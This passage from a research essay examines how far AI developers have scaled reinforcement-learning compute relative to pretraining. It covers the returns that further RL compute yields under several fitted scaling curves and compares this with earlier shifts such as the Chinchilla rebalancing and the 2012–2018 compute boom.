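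Anthropic could afford much larger runs. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that the company had computing power equal to more than a million H100s at the end of 2025. At 30% of their 8-bit peak speed, a million H100s perform $10^{26}$ operations in about two days. At $1.95 per H100-hour, Epoch AI's estimate of what Anthropic paid in 2024, that run would cost about $90 million. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, most of which went to research and development. Even if RL's inefficiency made a run five times as expensive, it would cost at most about a tenth of that research and development spending.

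Anthropic, then, largely sets its own limit on RL compute. It could increase RL compute several-fold, once, on many of its models by taking compute from experiments or training fewer models. Presumably it hasn't done so yet because it expected more benefit from experiments or lacked suitable problems for a longer run.

"Most" also leaves room for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on LessWrong, replied to backslashN that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and Opus 5.5 probably exceeded $10^{26}$ FLOP, while Opus 4.5 to 4.8 probably did not. He considered a figure of $3 \times 10^{26}$ 16-bit operations for Fable 5. An earlier calculation on the LessWrong page *My picture of the present in AI* gave about $10^{27}$ 8-bit operations for Mythos and for an OpenAI model known as Spud, assuming 300 megawatts of chips running for three months at 40% of peak speed. Such a calculation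 gives the size of a run that a company could carry out, but Anthropic's disclosure suggests that companies do not always train models that large.

If the largest runs took between $3 \times 10^{26}$ and $10^{27}$ FLOP, RL compute for most Claude models was at least three to ten times smaller than that, even for any model whose RL compute equaled its pretraining compute.

### OpenAI, Google and open-weight developers

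Just before GPT-5's release, the LessWrong article *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) guessed that the RL run for OpenAI's o3 took about as much GPU time as GPT-4's pretraining, and that AI companies had enough compute for about 30 times more. If RL compute grew tenfold every three to five months, a company would reach that limit in four to seven months, or by the end of 2025. OpenAI may have been slower, because a shortage of training data or of time for experiments probably held back GPT-5's post-training, but it has had more than a year since GPT-5 to solve those problems.

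Public estimates for Google cover only its total compute. Epoch AI guesses that Google DeepMind used slightly under half of its parent company's AI chips at the end of 2025, which would put it in the same range as OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Google has enough compute to run RL on the scale of pretraining, but this is not evidence that it has done so.

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, have disclosed more. Their figures for DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-Nemotron Ultra are far below parity, but they date from early 2025.

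### How fast the ceiling is rising

The table compares the pace Josh You assumed for RL in 2025 with recent growth in compute and spending, which limits RL compute after parity.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| RL compute, as assumed in May 2025 | 250- to 10,000-fold | 3–5 months |
| Compute of the largest training runs | 4- to 5-fold | 17–20 months |
| World capacity for running AI agents | 4.6-fold | 18 months |
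| Anthropic's compute spending | 4-fold | 20 months |
| World stock of AI computing power | 3.3-fold | 23 months |
| OpenAI's compute spending | 3-fold | 25 months |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold | 30 months |

The current growth rate is least certain for training runs, because Epoch AI has little data on closed models after early 2025. The spending figures are from November 2026, when Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, put Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter at nearly $10 billion. Compute grows somewhat faster than spending, because chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. OpenAI's threefold growth in spending therefore means about fourfold growth in compute. This matches Epoch AI's estimates of OpenAI's chips, which were equivalent to 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023, 400,000 a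 year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025.

Anthropic's compute spending has recently grown much faster than its average rate. It reportedly spent about $3 billion on compute in the first quarter of 2026, roughly tripling its quarterly bill in half a year. Higher prices explain part of this, and Epoch AI suspects Anthropic pays a large premium to rent Colossus 1 from xAI. Even so, the ceiling on its RL compute was probably rising more than fourfold a year in 2026, and its RL compute could grow that fast for a while.

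This can't last unless chip production speeds up. The world's stock of AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. But the computing power sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Juniewicz and You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026). If sales keep growing at that rate, growth in the stock will gradually slow to 2.5-fold a year. OpenAI and Anthropic can outpace the industry by taking a larger share of the chips, and they held only 15–20% at the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's illustration, if two companies with a combined 20% share quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples, they will hold about 80% after five years.

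RL may have a little more room to grow than these figures suggest, because it needs chips that are good at generating text. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. The comparison accounts for memory and the connections between chips as well as arithmetic speed. If RL benefits as much as other text generation, a company can generate more attempts per unit of raw computing power each year without changing how it divides its GPU-hours.

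### Which developers have probably reached parity

As of early December 2026, RL compute has almost certainly stopped growing at its early-2025 pace. If OpenAI had kept increasing it tenfold every four months after releasing o3 in April 2025, a new run would now need 100,000 times as much as o3's. OpenAI's total computing power has grown only about tenfold since then, assuming it kept growing fourfold a year. OpenAI could have kept up that pace only if o3's RL run had used less than 0.01% of the company's compute, or about $1.6 million at its 2025 spending. That is implausibly little for a model trained with ten times as much RL compute as o1.

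It is less certain that parity ended the fast growth. xAI probably reached parity in GPU-hours with Grok 4 in July 2025, though the evidence is its own loosely worded statements, and parity in FLOP is less likely than not for that model. OpenAI has probably also reached parity in GPU-hours, since it had the compute and a strong reason to use it, but it could still be a factor of two to five short of parity in FLOP. For Anthropic, parity in GPU-hours is somewhat more likely than not on at least some models. The only reason to think Google has reached parity is that it competes with these companies and has enough chips. For DeepSeek and other open-weight developers, figures from early 2025 are too old to support a judgement either way.

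## What additional reinforcement learning compute buys

RL compute can no longer grow tenfold every few months. How much this slows progress depends on $k_R$, the capability gained from each tenfold increase. No company has published enough to measure $k_R$ at the frontier. The available estimates come from a few of OpenAI's charts and from experiments on much smaller models, and they differ even on the shape of the curve relating capability to RL compute.

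### The slopes of OpenAI's charts

When OpenAI announced o1, it published two charts of the model's accuracy on the AIME, one against RL compute and one against inference compute. Both plot compute on a logarithmic axis spanning a factor of about 100. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares the two slopes. A hundred times more inference compute raised accuracy from roughly 20% to 80%, while a hundred times more RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. A tenfold increase therefore added 30 percentage points for inference compute and about 16 for RL compute.

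On a logarithmic axis, the slope for RL compute is half the slope for inference compute, so the same gain takes twice as many orders of magnitude. Going from 20% to 80% takes 100 times as much inference compute, so it should take about 10,000 times as much RL compute.

That figure is rounded. At exactly 16.5 points per tenfold increase in compute, a 60-point gain takes 3.6 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 4,300. On the chart from o3's launch, accuracy rises from about 26% to 88% over four orders of magnitude, three from o1's training and one from o3's. At that slope, the same 60-point gain takes a factor of about 7,400. Misreading a chart by a point or two can change the factor substantially, because the slope is used to calculate an exponent.

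Ord also checked the rule against charts that compare models at different answer lengths. If RL compute must grow by twice as many orders of magnitude as inference compute to produce the same gain, ten times more RL compute should be worth about three times more inference compute. o3 had ten times o1's RL compute, and it matches o1's accuracy with about a third of the tokens. Ord found the same threefold gap between o3 and GPT-5 on SWE-bench (software repair tasks) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions). This would fit the rule if GPT-5 had ten times o3's RL compute, but OpenAI hasn't said that it did, so the GPT-5 comparison doesn't really test the rule.

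### What a tenfold increase costs

These returns are poor, but at first, scaling up RL adds little to the total compute of a training run. In Ord's example, raising a model's RL compute from 1% to 10% of its pretraining compute multiplies the total by only about 1.1. The table continues the example with pretraining compute held fixed. The last column shows how long total training compute would take to grow by the required amount if it grew fourfold a year.

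| RL compute as a share of pretraining compute | Increase in total training compute | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| From 1% to 10% | 1.09-fold | 3 weeks |
| From 10% to 100% | 1.8-fold | 5 months |
| From 100% to 1,000% | 5.5-fold | 15 months |
| From 1,000% to 10,000% | 9.2-fold | 19 months |

Ord's slope implies a gain of about 45 AIME points a year when RL compute grows tenfold every four months, and 9 points a year when it grows fourfold a year, the pace after parity. The AIME is now too easy for these figures to be forecasts, but the slope also applies to tokens. A year of RL growth at the old pace cut the tokens needed for a given score about thirtyfold, while a year of growth after parity cuts them by half.

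A company with many users still benefits from halving the cost of every answer each year. Once RL compute equals pretraining compute, another tenfold increase in RL adds 4.5 times the cost of the original training run and saves about two thirds of the tokens. The increase pays for itself if the company would otherwise spend more than about 6.6 times the cost of that run on serving the model. When RL compute was 1% of pretraining compute, the threshold was about 0.13 times the cost of the training run. Large developers may therefore have a reason to keep buying RL compute after parity, but the case is less clear than before.

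Ord's most pessimistic estimate, that one GPT-sized step would take 1,000,000 times more RL compute, is also his least certain. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining compute. Two earlier studies, one of them on board games, suggest that matching a hundredfold increase in training compute takes roughly a thousandfold increase in inference compute, or 1.5 times as many orders of magnitude. Ord's estimate assumes that RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference, which gives the factor of 1,000,000, more than any company could afford. Both ratios are uncertain, and the estimate multiplies them in the exponent. Together they imply that pretraining has three times RL's slope. If it had only 1.5 to 2 times the slope, as one of Ord's critics guessed, the same step would take 1,000 to 10,000 times more RL compute. That is still expensive, but RL compute grew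 by a similar factor before parity.

In November 2025, Ord expected RL to produce perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability, at 10 or 100 times the compute then in use, before cheap scaling ended.

### A curve with a ceiling

A rising line on an accuracy chart must eventually flatten, because accuracy can't exceed 100%. Ord assumes OpenAI's lines are the middle of an S-curve. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the whole curve in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. Working mostly at Meta, they used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on RL runs, mainly with an 8-billion-parameter model and 53,000 mathematics problems. The longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours, about as many as DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, the first stage of its R1 project, though DeepSeek's chips were older.

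Every 100 training steps, the researchers tested the model on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training, with 16 attempts at each. They then fitted this curve to the pass rate, the share of attempts that were correct:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_0$ is the pass rate at the start and $C$ is the RL compute so far. $A$ is the ceiling, the pass rate the run would approach with unlimited compute. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve climbs around that point.

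The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run, and the second 50,000 closely followed its extrapolation towards a ceiling of 64.5%. A power law, the usual choice for pretraining, did much worse. It predicted a ceiling of 100% when fitted to the data between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, and 74% when fitted without the first 5,000.

Khatri and colleagues also asked which choices raise the ceiling and which only help a model reach it sooner. Their recipe, ScaleRL, combines the best options they found. Its standard version has a ceiling of 61% and a midpoint of about 2,500 GPU-hours.

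| Change | Ceiling | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the last layer, tested on an earlier recipe | From 52% to 61% | Not the main effect |
| Longer answers, from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens | From 61% to 64.5% | Slower, midpoint near 11,300 GPU-hours |
| Larger batches, from 768 to 2,048 | From 61% to 64.5% | Slower, midpoint near 10,900 GPU-hours |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | From 61% to 71% | Midpoint near 4,200 GPU-hours, but it passes the small model with a sixth of the RL compute |
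| Letting training and answer-writing run continuously side by side | Little change | Much faster |
| Different ways of averaging or normalizing rewards | Little change | Small differences |

More precise arithmetic is a small change that brings a surprisingly large gain. One group of chips generates the attempts and another updates the model, and their software computes slightly different probabilities for the same token. The training algorithm depends on the ratio between those probabilities, so small rounding errors can spoil the updates. The loss function, the formula that turns rewards into changes to the model, also had a large effect. In the better versions, a token whose probability has changed a lot still contributes to learning, with a capped weight, whereas the older version can exclude it.

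These gains don't simply add up. When the researchers removed one improvement at a time from the finished recipe, the ceiling almost always stayed within about two points, and mainly the speed changed. Several of the improvements apparently solve overlapping problems.

The ceiling is specific to the model, problem set and training recipe used. More compute in these experiments meant more passes through the same 53,000 problems, so the curve can't show what would happen if a company kept adding new problems.

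### A tenfold increase on two curves

The run with the larger batches has a midpoint of 10,909 GPU-hours, a steepness of 1.70 and a ceiling of 64.5%. Suppose that the model started at 25%, a figure chosen for illustration. At 10,000 GPU-hours the formula gives

$$R = 25 + \frac{64.5 - 25}{1 + (10{,}909/10{,}000)^{1.70}} \approx 43\%$$

and at 100,000 GPU-hours it gives 64%. A forecaster with only these two measurements could also draw a straight line through them on a logarithmic axis.

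| RL compute (GPU-hours) | Log-linear curve | Saturating curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 43% | 43% |
| 100,000 | 64% | 64% |
| 1,000,000 | 84% | 64.5% |

The next tenfold increase in RL compute adds 20 points on one curve and less than one point on the saturating curve. On the saturating curve, RL progress stops because the training recipe has reached its limit, even if compute keeps growing at the old pace.

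Accuracy on OpenAI's o3 chart climbs fairly steadily over a 10,000-fold range of compute, which doesn't look like a single curve of this kind. With a steepness of 1.70, a run goes from 10% to 90% of its total gain while compute grows about 13-fold. Either OpenAI's curve is much flatter or, more likely, the line joins several curves, since o3 was a new training run with different methods and data. A company could stay near a straight line for a long time by replacing each training recipe before its gains run out, but it would have to keep finding better recipes as well as adding compute.

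Comparisons between a straight line and a curve that levels off are inconclusive. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, fitted both to 200 steps of RL on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and the two fits were often almost identical. The researchers then trained for another 150 steps, bringing compute to nearly twice the original amount. A run on mathematics problems alone stayed closer to the straight line, while a run with some coding problems added levelled off. Predictions were less reliable for coding and planning tests than for mathematics. Cheng and colleagues note that Meta reported log-linear gains for its Muse Spark model in April 2026, but those were training scores plotted against RL steps.

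Both this experiment and the longest ScaleRL run tested predictions over only a doubling of compute. Forecasting the effect of the next tenfold increase requires extrapolating more than three times as far on a logarithmic scale.

### Larger models learn more from the same RL

A third shape comes from Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. They trained 63 models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on about 50,000 mathematics problems. Their measure was the failure rate $L$, the share of held-out problems that the model gets wrong:

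$$\log L = -k(N)\,\log C + E(N), \qquad k(N) = \frac{K_{\max}}{1 + N_0/N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $E(N)$ sets the starting level. The learning efficiency $k(N)$ grows with model size but can't exceed $K_{\max}$, and it reaches half that limit when $N$ equals $N_0$.

Under this law, each tenfold increase in RL compute removes the same fraction of the remaining failures. If the first cuts failures from 50% to 40%, the second cuts them to 32% and the third to about 26%. The gains shrink from 10 to 8 to about 6 percentage points, but there is no ceiling below a perfect score. These returns are worse than on Ord's straight line but much better than on ScaleRL's curve near its ceiling.

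Larger models generally learned more from the same RL compute, though the advantage grew little beyond 32 billion parameters. At equal compute, the 32-billion model was ahead of the 72-billion model early on because a smaller model completes more training steps. Tan and colleagues fitted the law to the smaller models and used it to predict the 72-billion model's progress closely. A law of the same form fitted Meta's Llama 3 models from 1 to 70 billion parameters, although those models scored lower.

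Two other results bear on how far a company can scale RL. First, reusing each problem up to 25 times did no clear harm if the total amount of training stayed the same, but 100 repetitions caused overfitting. A company may therefore run short of problems later than its number of unique problems suggests. Second, training on mathematics improved results on other mathematics tests but hardly helped with coding or science questions, and larger models got worse at logic puzzles. Cheng and colleagues also found gains on some subjects and losses on others, depending on the model and the training data. More RL could therefore raise AIME scores steeply while barely improving performance on work that the training didn't cover, and covering that work takes part of the RL budget.

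### How to divide a budget between pretraining and RL

All of these curves start from a finished pretrained model. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) varied pretraining and post-training together in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They used chess because this would be far too expensive with large language models. They first trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict moves in human games, then to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. Finally, they ran RL on puzzles, rewarding a model only if it got every move right.

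From 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, they derived a joint law:

$$R = f(L_{\text{pt}}) + g(N,T)\,\big(\log_{10} C_{\text{RL}} - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

$R$ is the share of puzzles solved at the first attempt, $L_{\text{pt}}$ is the pretraining loss, $N$ is the number of parameters and $T$ is the number of pretraining tokens. $C_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference amount of RL compute, $10^{20}$ FLOP. The first term is the model's score at that amount, which is higher when pretraining loss is lower. The second term makes the score rise linearly with the logarithm of RL compute, with a slope $g$ that depends mostly on the number of pretraining tokens. Pretraining on ten times as many tokens adds about 1.7 percentage points to the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute.

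Better pretraining therefore raises both the starting level and the return on RL. It also seems to raise the ceiling. Only the 20-million-parameter models came close enough to a plateau to estimate their ceilings, which ranged from 12% to 47% and were higher for models with lower pretraining loss. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in the score and slope when they trained a 1-billion-parameter language model on mathematics and stopped pretraining at 14 different points. The earlier formula for yearly progress treats gains from pretraining and RL as separate. If they reinforce each other, renewed growth in pretraining can make up for more of the slowdown in RL after parity.

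The law also gives the best way to divide a budget. Suppose that capability is $k_P \log_{10} C_P + k_R \log_{10} C_R$, where $C_P$ and $C_R$ are pretraining and RL compute and their sum is fixed. At the best split, moving a little compute from one stage to the other gains nothing, which happens when

$$\frac{C_R}{C_P} = \frac{k_R}{k_P}$$

If the returns to RL and pretraining both stay constant, RL's share of the budget doesn't change as the budget grows. In the chess experiments, RL's share rose from about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model to 28% for a 680-million-parameter one. Pretraining loss has a floor, so each further tenfold increase in pretraining lowers the loss by less, while extra pretraining tokens make RL more productive. Both effects raise $k_R/k_P$ as the budget grows. With a small budget, a model that starts RL too early is too weak to benefit much from it.

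Ord's numbers happen to give a similar answer. If six orders of magnitude of RL compute match two of pretraining, $k_R/k_P$ is one third and RL's best share is 25%. A company that splits compute evenly between the two is acting as if a tenfold increase in RL were worth as much as one in pretraining. It may have good reasons, since RL can teach skills that ordinary text doesn't contain and can be repeated on an existing model without repeating pretraining. The loss from using too much RL is also small. With $k_R/k_P$ at one third, an even split does as well as the best split would with about 12% less compute. Shen and colleagues likewise found that scores hardly changed near the best split.

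A company may therefore have reason to slow the growth of RL compute even before it matches pretraining compute. If the best share of compute to devote to RL rises slowly, RL compute would grow only slightly faster than total compute, so the rising share wouldn't necessarily bring another burst of growth.

The percentages may not carry over to frontier models. The researchers' largest simulated budget was $10^{21}$ FLOP, five orders of magnitude below the largest language-model runs. When they left out all models of one size and predicted their results from the others, the typical error was 1.3 to 1.7 percentage points for the three smaller sizes but 4.8 for the largest, the case most like forecasting. Chess has exact rules, uses only 81 tokens and requires almost no knowledge of the world. The law also describes only the part of the curve before saturation. On easier puzzles, the stronger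 models were already near the maximum score and their slopes shrank.

### How well Ord's estimate survives criticism

Ord's evidence is thin because it comes from a few points on charts from one company, OpenAI, and the RL curves cover only versions of the AIME, which has 30 problems a year. He notes that OpenAI has published no such curves for other benchmarks. The finding that RL gains follow the logarithm of compute has better support, since the smaller experiments show roughly the same pattern over part of their range. The claim that gains from RL compute have half the slope of gains from inference compute rests almost entirely on OpenAI's charts.

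Longer answers may explain some of the poor slope. During R1-Zero's training, the average answer grew roughly linearly, from about 500 tokens to 9,000 over 8,000 steps. If length rises in proportion to steps, total compute rises with the square of steps, so a hundredfold increase in compute allows only ten times as many steps. A model that improves with the logarithm of steps would then show half the slope when plotted against the logarithm of compute. Ord had linked the poor scaling to the small amount of information that RL extracts per FLOP, but a constant disadvantage of that kind would shift the whole curve to the right without flattening it. A company could limit answer length to avoid the flattening, but longer answers raised the performance ceiling in the ScaleRL experiments, so the limit would lower it.

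A more basic objection is that extra inference can't always replace RL. Ord's exchange rate applies where more RL and more inference both still improve performance, and a model without RL may stop improving long before it has used a hundred times more tokens. The experimental evidence is mixed. When Cheng and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any of 1,024 attempts was right, the original model solved more problems than the RL-trained one on most tests, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a task that the original Qwen model rarely solved, RL raised the share of problems solved from 34% to 51%. In chess, RL mostly reinforced good moves on easy puzzles, but on hard ones it sometimes brought out correct moves that the model had almost never produced.

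However, success in one of 1,024 attempts is useful only if someone can tell which attempt is right. RL makes the first attempt more reliable, and in Ord's own comparison o3 beats o1 at the same number of tokens. Ord argues that this gain is smaller than the one from RL making much longer answers useful. If so, RL and inference compute are partly complements, and an exchange rate between them understates what RL contributes.

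Better methods are the largest factor that a curve for a fixed recipe leaves out. In the ScaleRL experiments, more precise arithmetic in one layer raised the performance ceiling by nine points, which no amount of compute could have done with the old recipe. OpenAI's o3 chart, by contrast, may include gains from such improvements. If better data and algorithms produced part of o3's gain, the true return on RL compute was even lower than Ord's estimate.

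That would make Ord's view of RL compute more accurate but weaken the case for a sharp slowdown, because growth in RL compute would account for less of the earlier progress. On the AIME, Ord's slope of 45 points a year is still large enough to support the catch-up reading. None of these studies measures $k_R$ at the frontier for other kinds of work.

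## Earlier shifts in how compute was spent: Chinchilla and other precedents

Developers had already changed how they divided up compute before reasoning RL arrived, and enough time has passed to see how some of those changes affected the pace of progress. The closest precedent is from 2022, when developers learned that they had been making language models too large and training them on too little text.

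### Two rules for spending extra compute

Pretraining compute is roughly $C = 6ND$, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. On a fixed budget, a model with twice as many parameters can learn from only half as many tokens. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) advised spending extra compute mainly on larger models, because they found that these learn more from each token. They concluded that it is better to stop training a large model early than to finish training a small one. Under their rule, $N$ grows as $C^{0.73}$ and $D$ as $C^{0.27}$, so a developer with ten times the compute should use about 5.4 times as many parameters and 1.9 times as many tokens.

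Developers increased the size of their largest models from 175 billion parameters in OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 to 530 billion in a model from Microsoft and Nvidia, while keeping the training data at about 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and found a different rule. Parameters and tokens should grow in about equal proportion, so with ten times the compute, each should grow about 3.2 times. They traced the disagreement partly to the learning-rate schedule, which shrinks the adjustments made to a model as training nears its end. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for every run and read off results partway through, which made short runs look worse than they were. Many of their models were also very small. The newer rule has held up well, and *Evaluating the Robustness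 of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed it.

### Gopher and Chinchilla

DeepMind tested the new rule by training a model called Chinchilla with about the same compute as its earlier model Gopher. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters, compared with Gopher's 280 billion, but was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Forecasters had expected the best model to reach only 63.4% by June 2023, more than a year later.

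A formula for pretraining loss allows an estimate of how much compute the better split was worth:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$E$ is the loss that would remain with a model of unlimited size and unlimited data, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is that from having too few tokens.

Hoffmann and colleagues' published values for the five constants were slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted the formula to 240 of the data points, which they recovered from the colours in one of the original charts. Hoffmann and colleagues' fitting program had stopped too early, and they had also rounded its results too much. Their published constants imply that about 70 tokens per parameter is best at Chinchilla's scale, although DeepMind had used 20.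 The corrected constants imply about 20, which agrees with DeepMind's two other methods.

| | Gopher, original fit | Chinchilla, original fit | Gopher, corrected fit | Chinchilla, corrected fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unavoidable loss | 1.693 | 1.693 | 1.817 | 1.817 |
| Loss from limited size | 0.053 | 0.085 | 0.050 | 0.081 |
| Loss from limited data | 0.221 | 0.142 | 0.132 | 0.075 |
| Total | 1.967 | 1.921 | 2.000 | 1.974 |

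Now suppose that DeepMind had kept to the old rule and enlarged Gopher until it matched Chinchilla. If Gopher's compute grows by a factor $s$, its parameters grow by $s^{0.73}$ and its tokens by $s^{0.27}$, so $s$ has to satisfy

$$\frac{A}{(N_G\, s^{0.73})^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(D_G\, s^{0.27})^{\beta}} = L_{\text{Chinchilla}} - E$$

where $N_G$ and $D_G$ are Gopher's parameters and tokens. With the original constants $s$ is 5.7, and the enlarged Gopher has a trillion parameters and learns from 480 billion tokens. That takes 4.9 times Chinchilla's compute. With the corrected constants $s$ is 3.0, and the model has 620 billion parameters, 400 billion tokens and 2.6 times Chinchilla's compute.

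The corrected fit describes the data better, so its estimate of 2.6 is preferable. When total training compute grows fourfold a year, a 2.6-fold gain equals about 8 months of growth. The original fit gives about 14 months.

### Why developers can collect the gain only once

Increasing parameters by 1% takes as much compute as increasing tokens by 1%. On the corrected fit, the extra tokens would have lowered Gopher's loss 2.8 times as much as the extra parameters, so shifting compute from size to data was clearly worthwhile. For Chinchilla, the two reductions are within 3% of each other. A developer at that point can still lower the loss by using more compute, but not by dividing the same amount differently.

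Similarly, moving compute from pretraining to RL stops producing extra gains once the best split is reached.

The old and new rules lead to similar models at small compute budgets but very different ones at large budgets, so the gain from switching grows with scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) derived a formula for this gain in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, using the original constants. The table shows the formula's results with both the original and the corrected constants.

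| Training compute (FLOP) | Model under the old rule | Saving from the new rule, original fit | Saving, corrected fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{20}$ | 1.4 billion parameters, 12 billion tokens | 1.2-fold | 1.1-fold |
| $10^{22}$ | 41 billion parameters, 40 billion tokens | 3.4-fold | 2.2-fold |
| $10^{24}$ | 1.2 trillion parameters, 140 billion tokens | 18-fold | 8-fold |
| $10^{26}$ | 34 trillion parameters, 480 billion tokens | 130-fold | 39-fold |

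The lower rows exaggerate what developers gained, because nobody followed the old rule as far as those rows assume. At Gopher's budget, this version of the rule gives about 800 billion parameters and 120 billion tokens, much further from the best split than Gopher was. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used a version closer to developers' actual practice and found a smaller saving, from 1.75-fold at the scale of GPT-2 to fourfold at the scale of PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model from 2022.

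Even so, Chinchilla's recipe made all later compute somewhat more effective, in addition to giving a one-time gain. On the corrected fit, a tenfold increase in compute removes about 27% of Gopher's avoidable loss under the old rule and 34% of Chinchilla's under the new one. A reallocation of compute can therefore change the later rate of progress.

### How much of past progress came from the rebalancing

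Gundlach and colleagues also estimated how much the correction contributed to the longer-term improvement in pretraining methods. They measured each improvement by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to reach a given loss. The largest single change was the move after 2017 from the LSTM to the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. To estimate its gain, they trained small versions of both designs and extrapolated to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, about $10^{22}$ FLOP.

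| Source of improvement, 2012–2023 | Compute-equivalent gain | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352-fold | 72% |
| From the Kaplan to the Chinchilla rule | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All other changes counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | 3,360-fold | 100% |

The 3.7-fold figure is calculated from the loss formula and assumes that developers followed one rule and then the other, but Gundlach and colleagues say that the recipe for many models is unknown. The transformer figure is even less certain, because the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters. When the researchers changed the measured difference in scaling between the two designs by 25% in either direction, the total ranged from 485-fold to almost 36,000-fold.

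The two biggest gains both depend on scale. Even within the small range of the experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. If a developer had adopted the transformer in 2017 and kept buying more compute, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM would have grown every year, even without new ideas.

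Measured progress depends on the model chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of ever larger transformers that all use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only part of the network. The efficiency of these models improves by 63% a year compared with LSTMs of matching performance, but they stay twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so by that comparison the yearly improvement is zero.

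### The scale-up of 2012 to 2018

An earlier burst of growth looks even more like the rise of RL compute. According to OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), compute for the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than elevenfold a year. Before 2012, it had doubled about every two years. It grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet, the image-recognition system that started the deep-learning boom, and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program.

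In this case companies redirected money and existing chips into single training runs. AlexNet had shown that neural networks benefit from heavy computation, and early projects spent very little compared with what a large technology company could afford. Some observers saw at once that the trend could not last. *On AI and Compute*, an early review of the debate, reports that the researcher Ben Garfinkel expected it to stop soon.

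According to *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, the compute used in the largest training runs doubled about ten times between 2015 and 2018, but less than doubled between 2018 and 2021. GPT-3 used only about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, which was almost three years older. To stay on the old trend, the largest run of 2021 would have needed around 100 times GPT-3's compute.

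OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time came from one line drawn through only 15 systems, and it may combine a steady trend with a jump. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covers 123 notable models and separates ordinary ones from a group of unusually large ones that large companies began to train in late 2015. Compute for ordinary models doubled every 5.7 months throughout. Compute for the large ones started two to three orders of magnitude higher and then doubled every 9.9 months. Five years of growth at the ordinary rate accounts for about 3.2 of the 5.5 orders of magnitude between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero. The remaining 2.3 are about the size of the jump to the large models.

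If the catch-up reading is right, people who extrapolate the gains of reasoning models are making this mistake. The evidence for the precedent is suggestive but not strong, because Sevilla and colleagues had only 16 large models, chose them partly by intuition, and warn that the slower growth within that group might be noise.

Later changes in capabilities give the catch-up reading less support. Compute for language models was still catching up with the largest systems and kept rising quickly until about 2020. GPT-3 came out in the middle of the stall in the largest training runs and was much more general than AlphaGo Zero. Companies had found a better use for about the same amount of compute. No index of capability covers both game-playing programs and language models, so nobody can say whether AI progress as a whole slowed between 2018 and 2021, though it clearly did not stop.

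The stall also led to mistaken forecasts. *We have achieved Noob Gains in AI* argued that recent progress had come from easy gains that would soon run out. A commenter restated this as the "one-time using-up of a compute overhang", after which models would not get much larger than PaLM for the foreseeable future. Training PaLM took about $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. By 2025 the largest runs had passed $10^{26}$, at least forty times as much. The argument, which resembles the present one about RL, failed because companies raised their total budgets again once language models looked profitable.

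### Small models trained for longer

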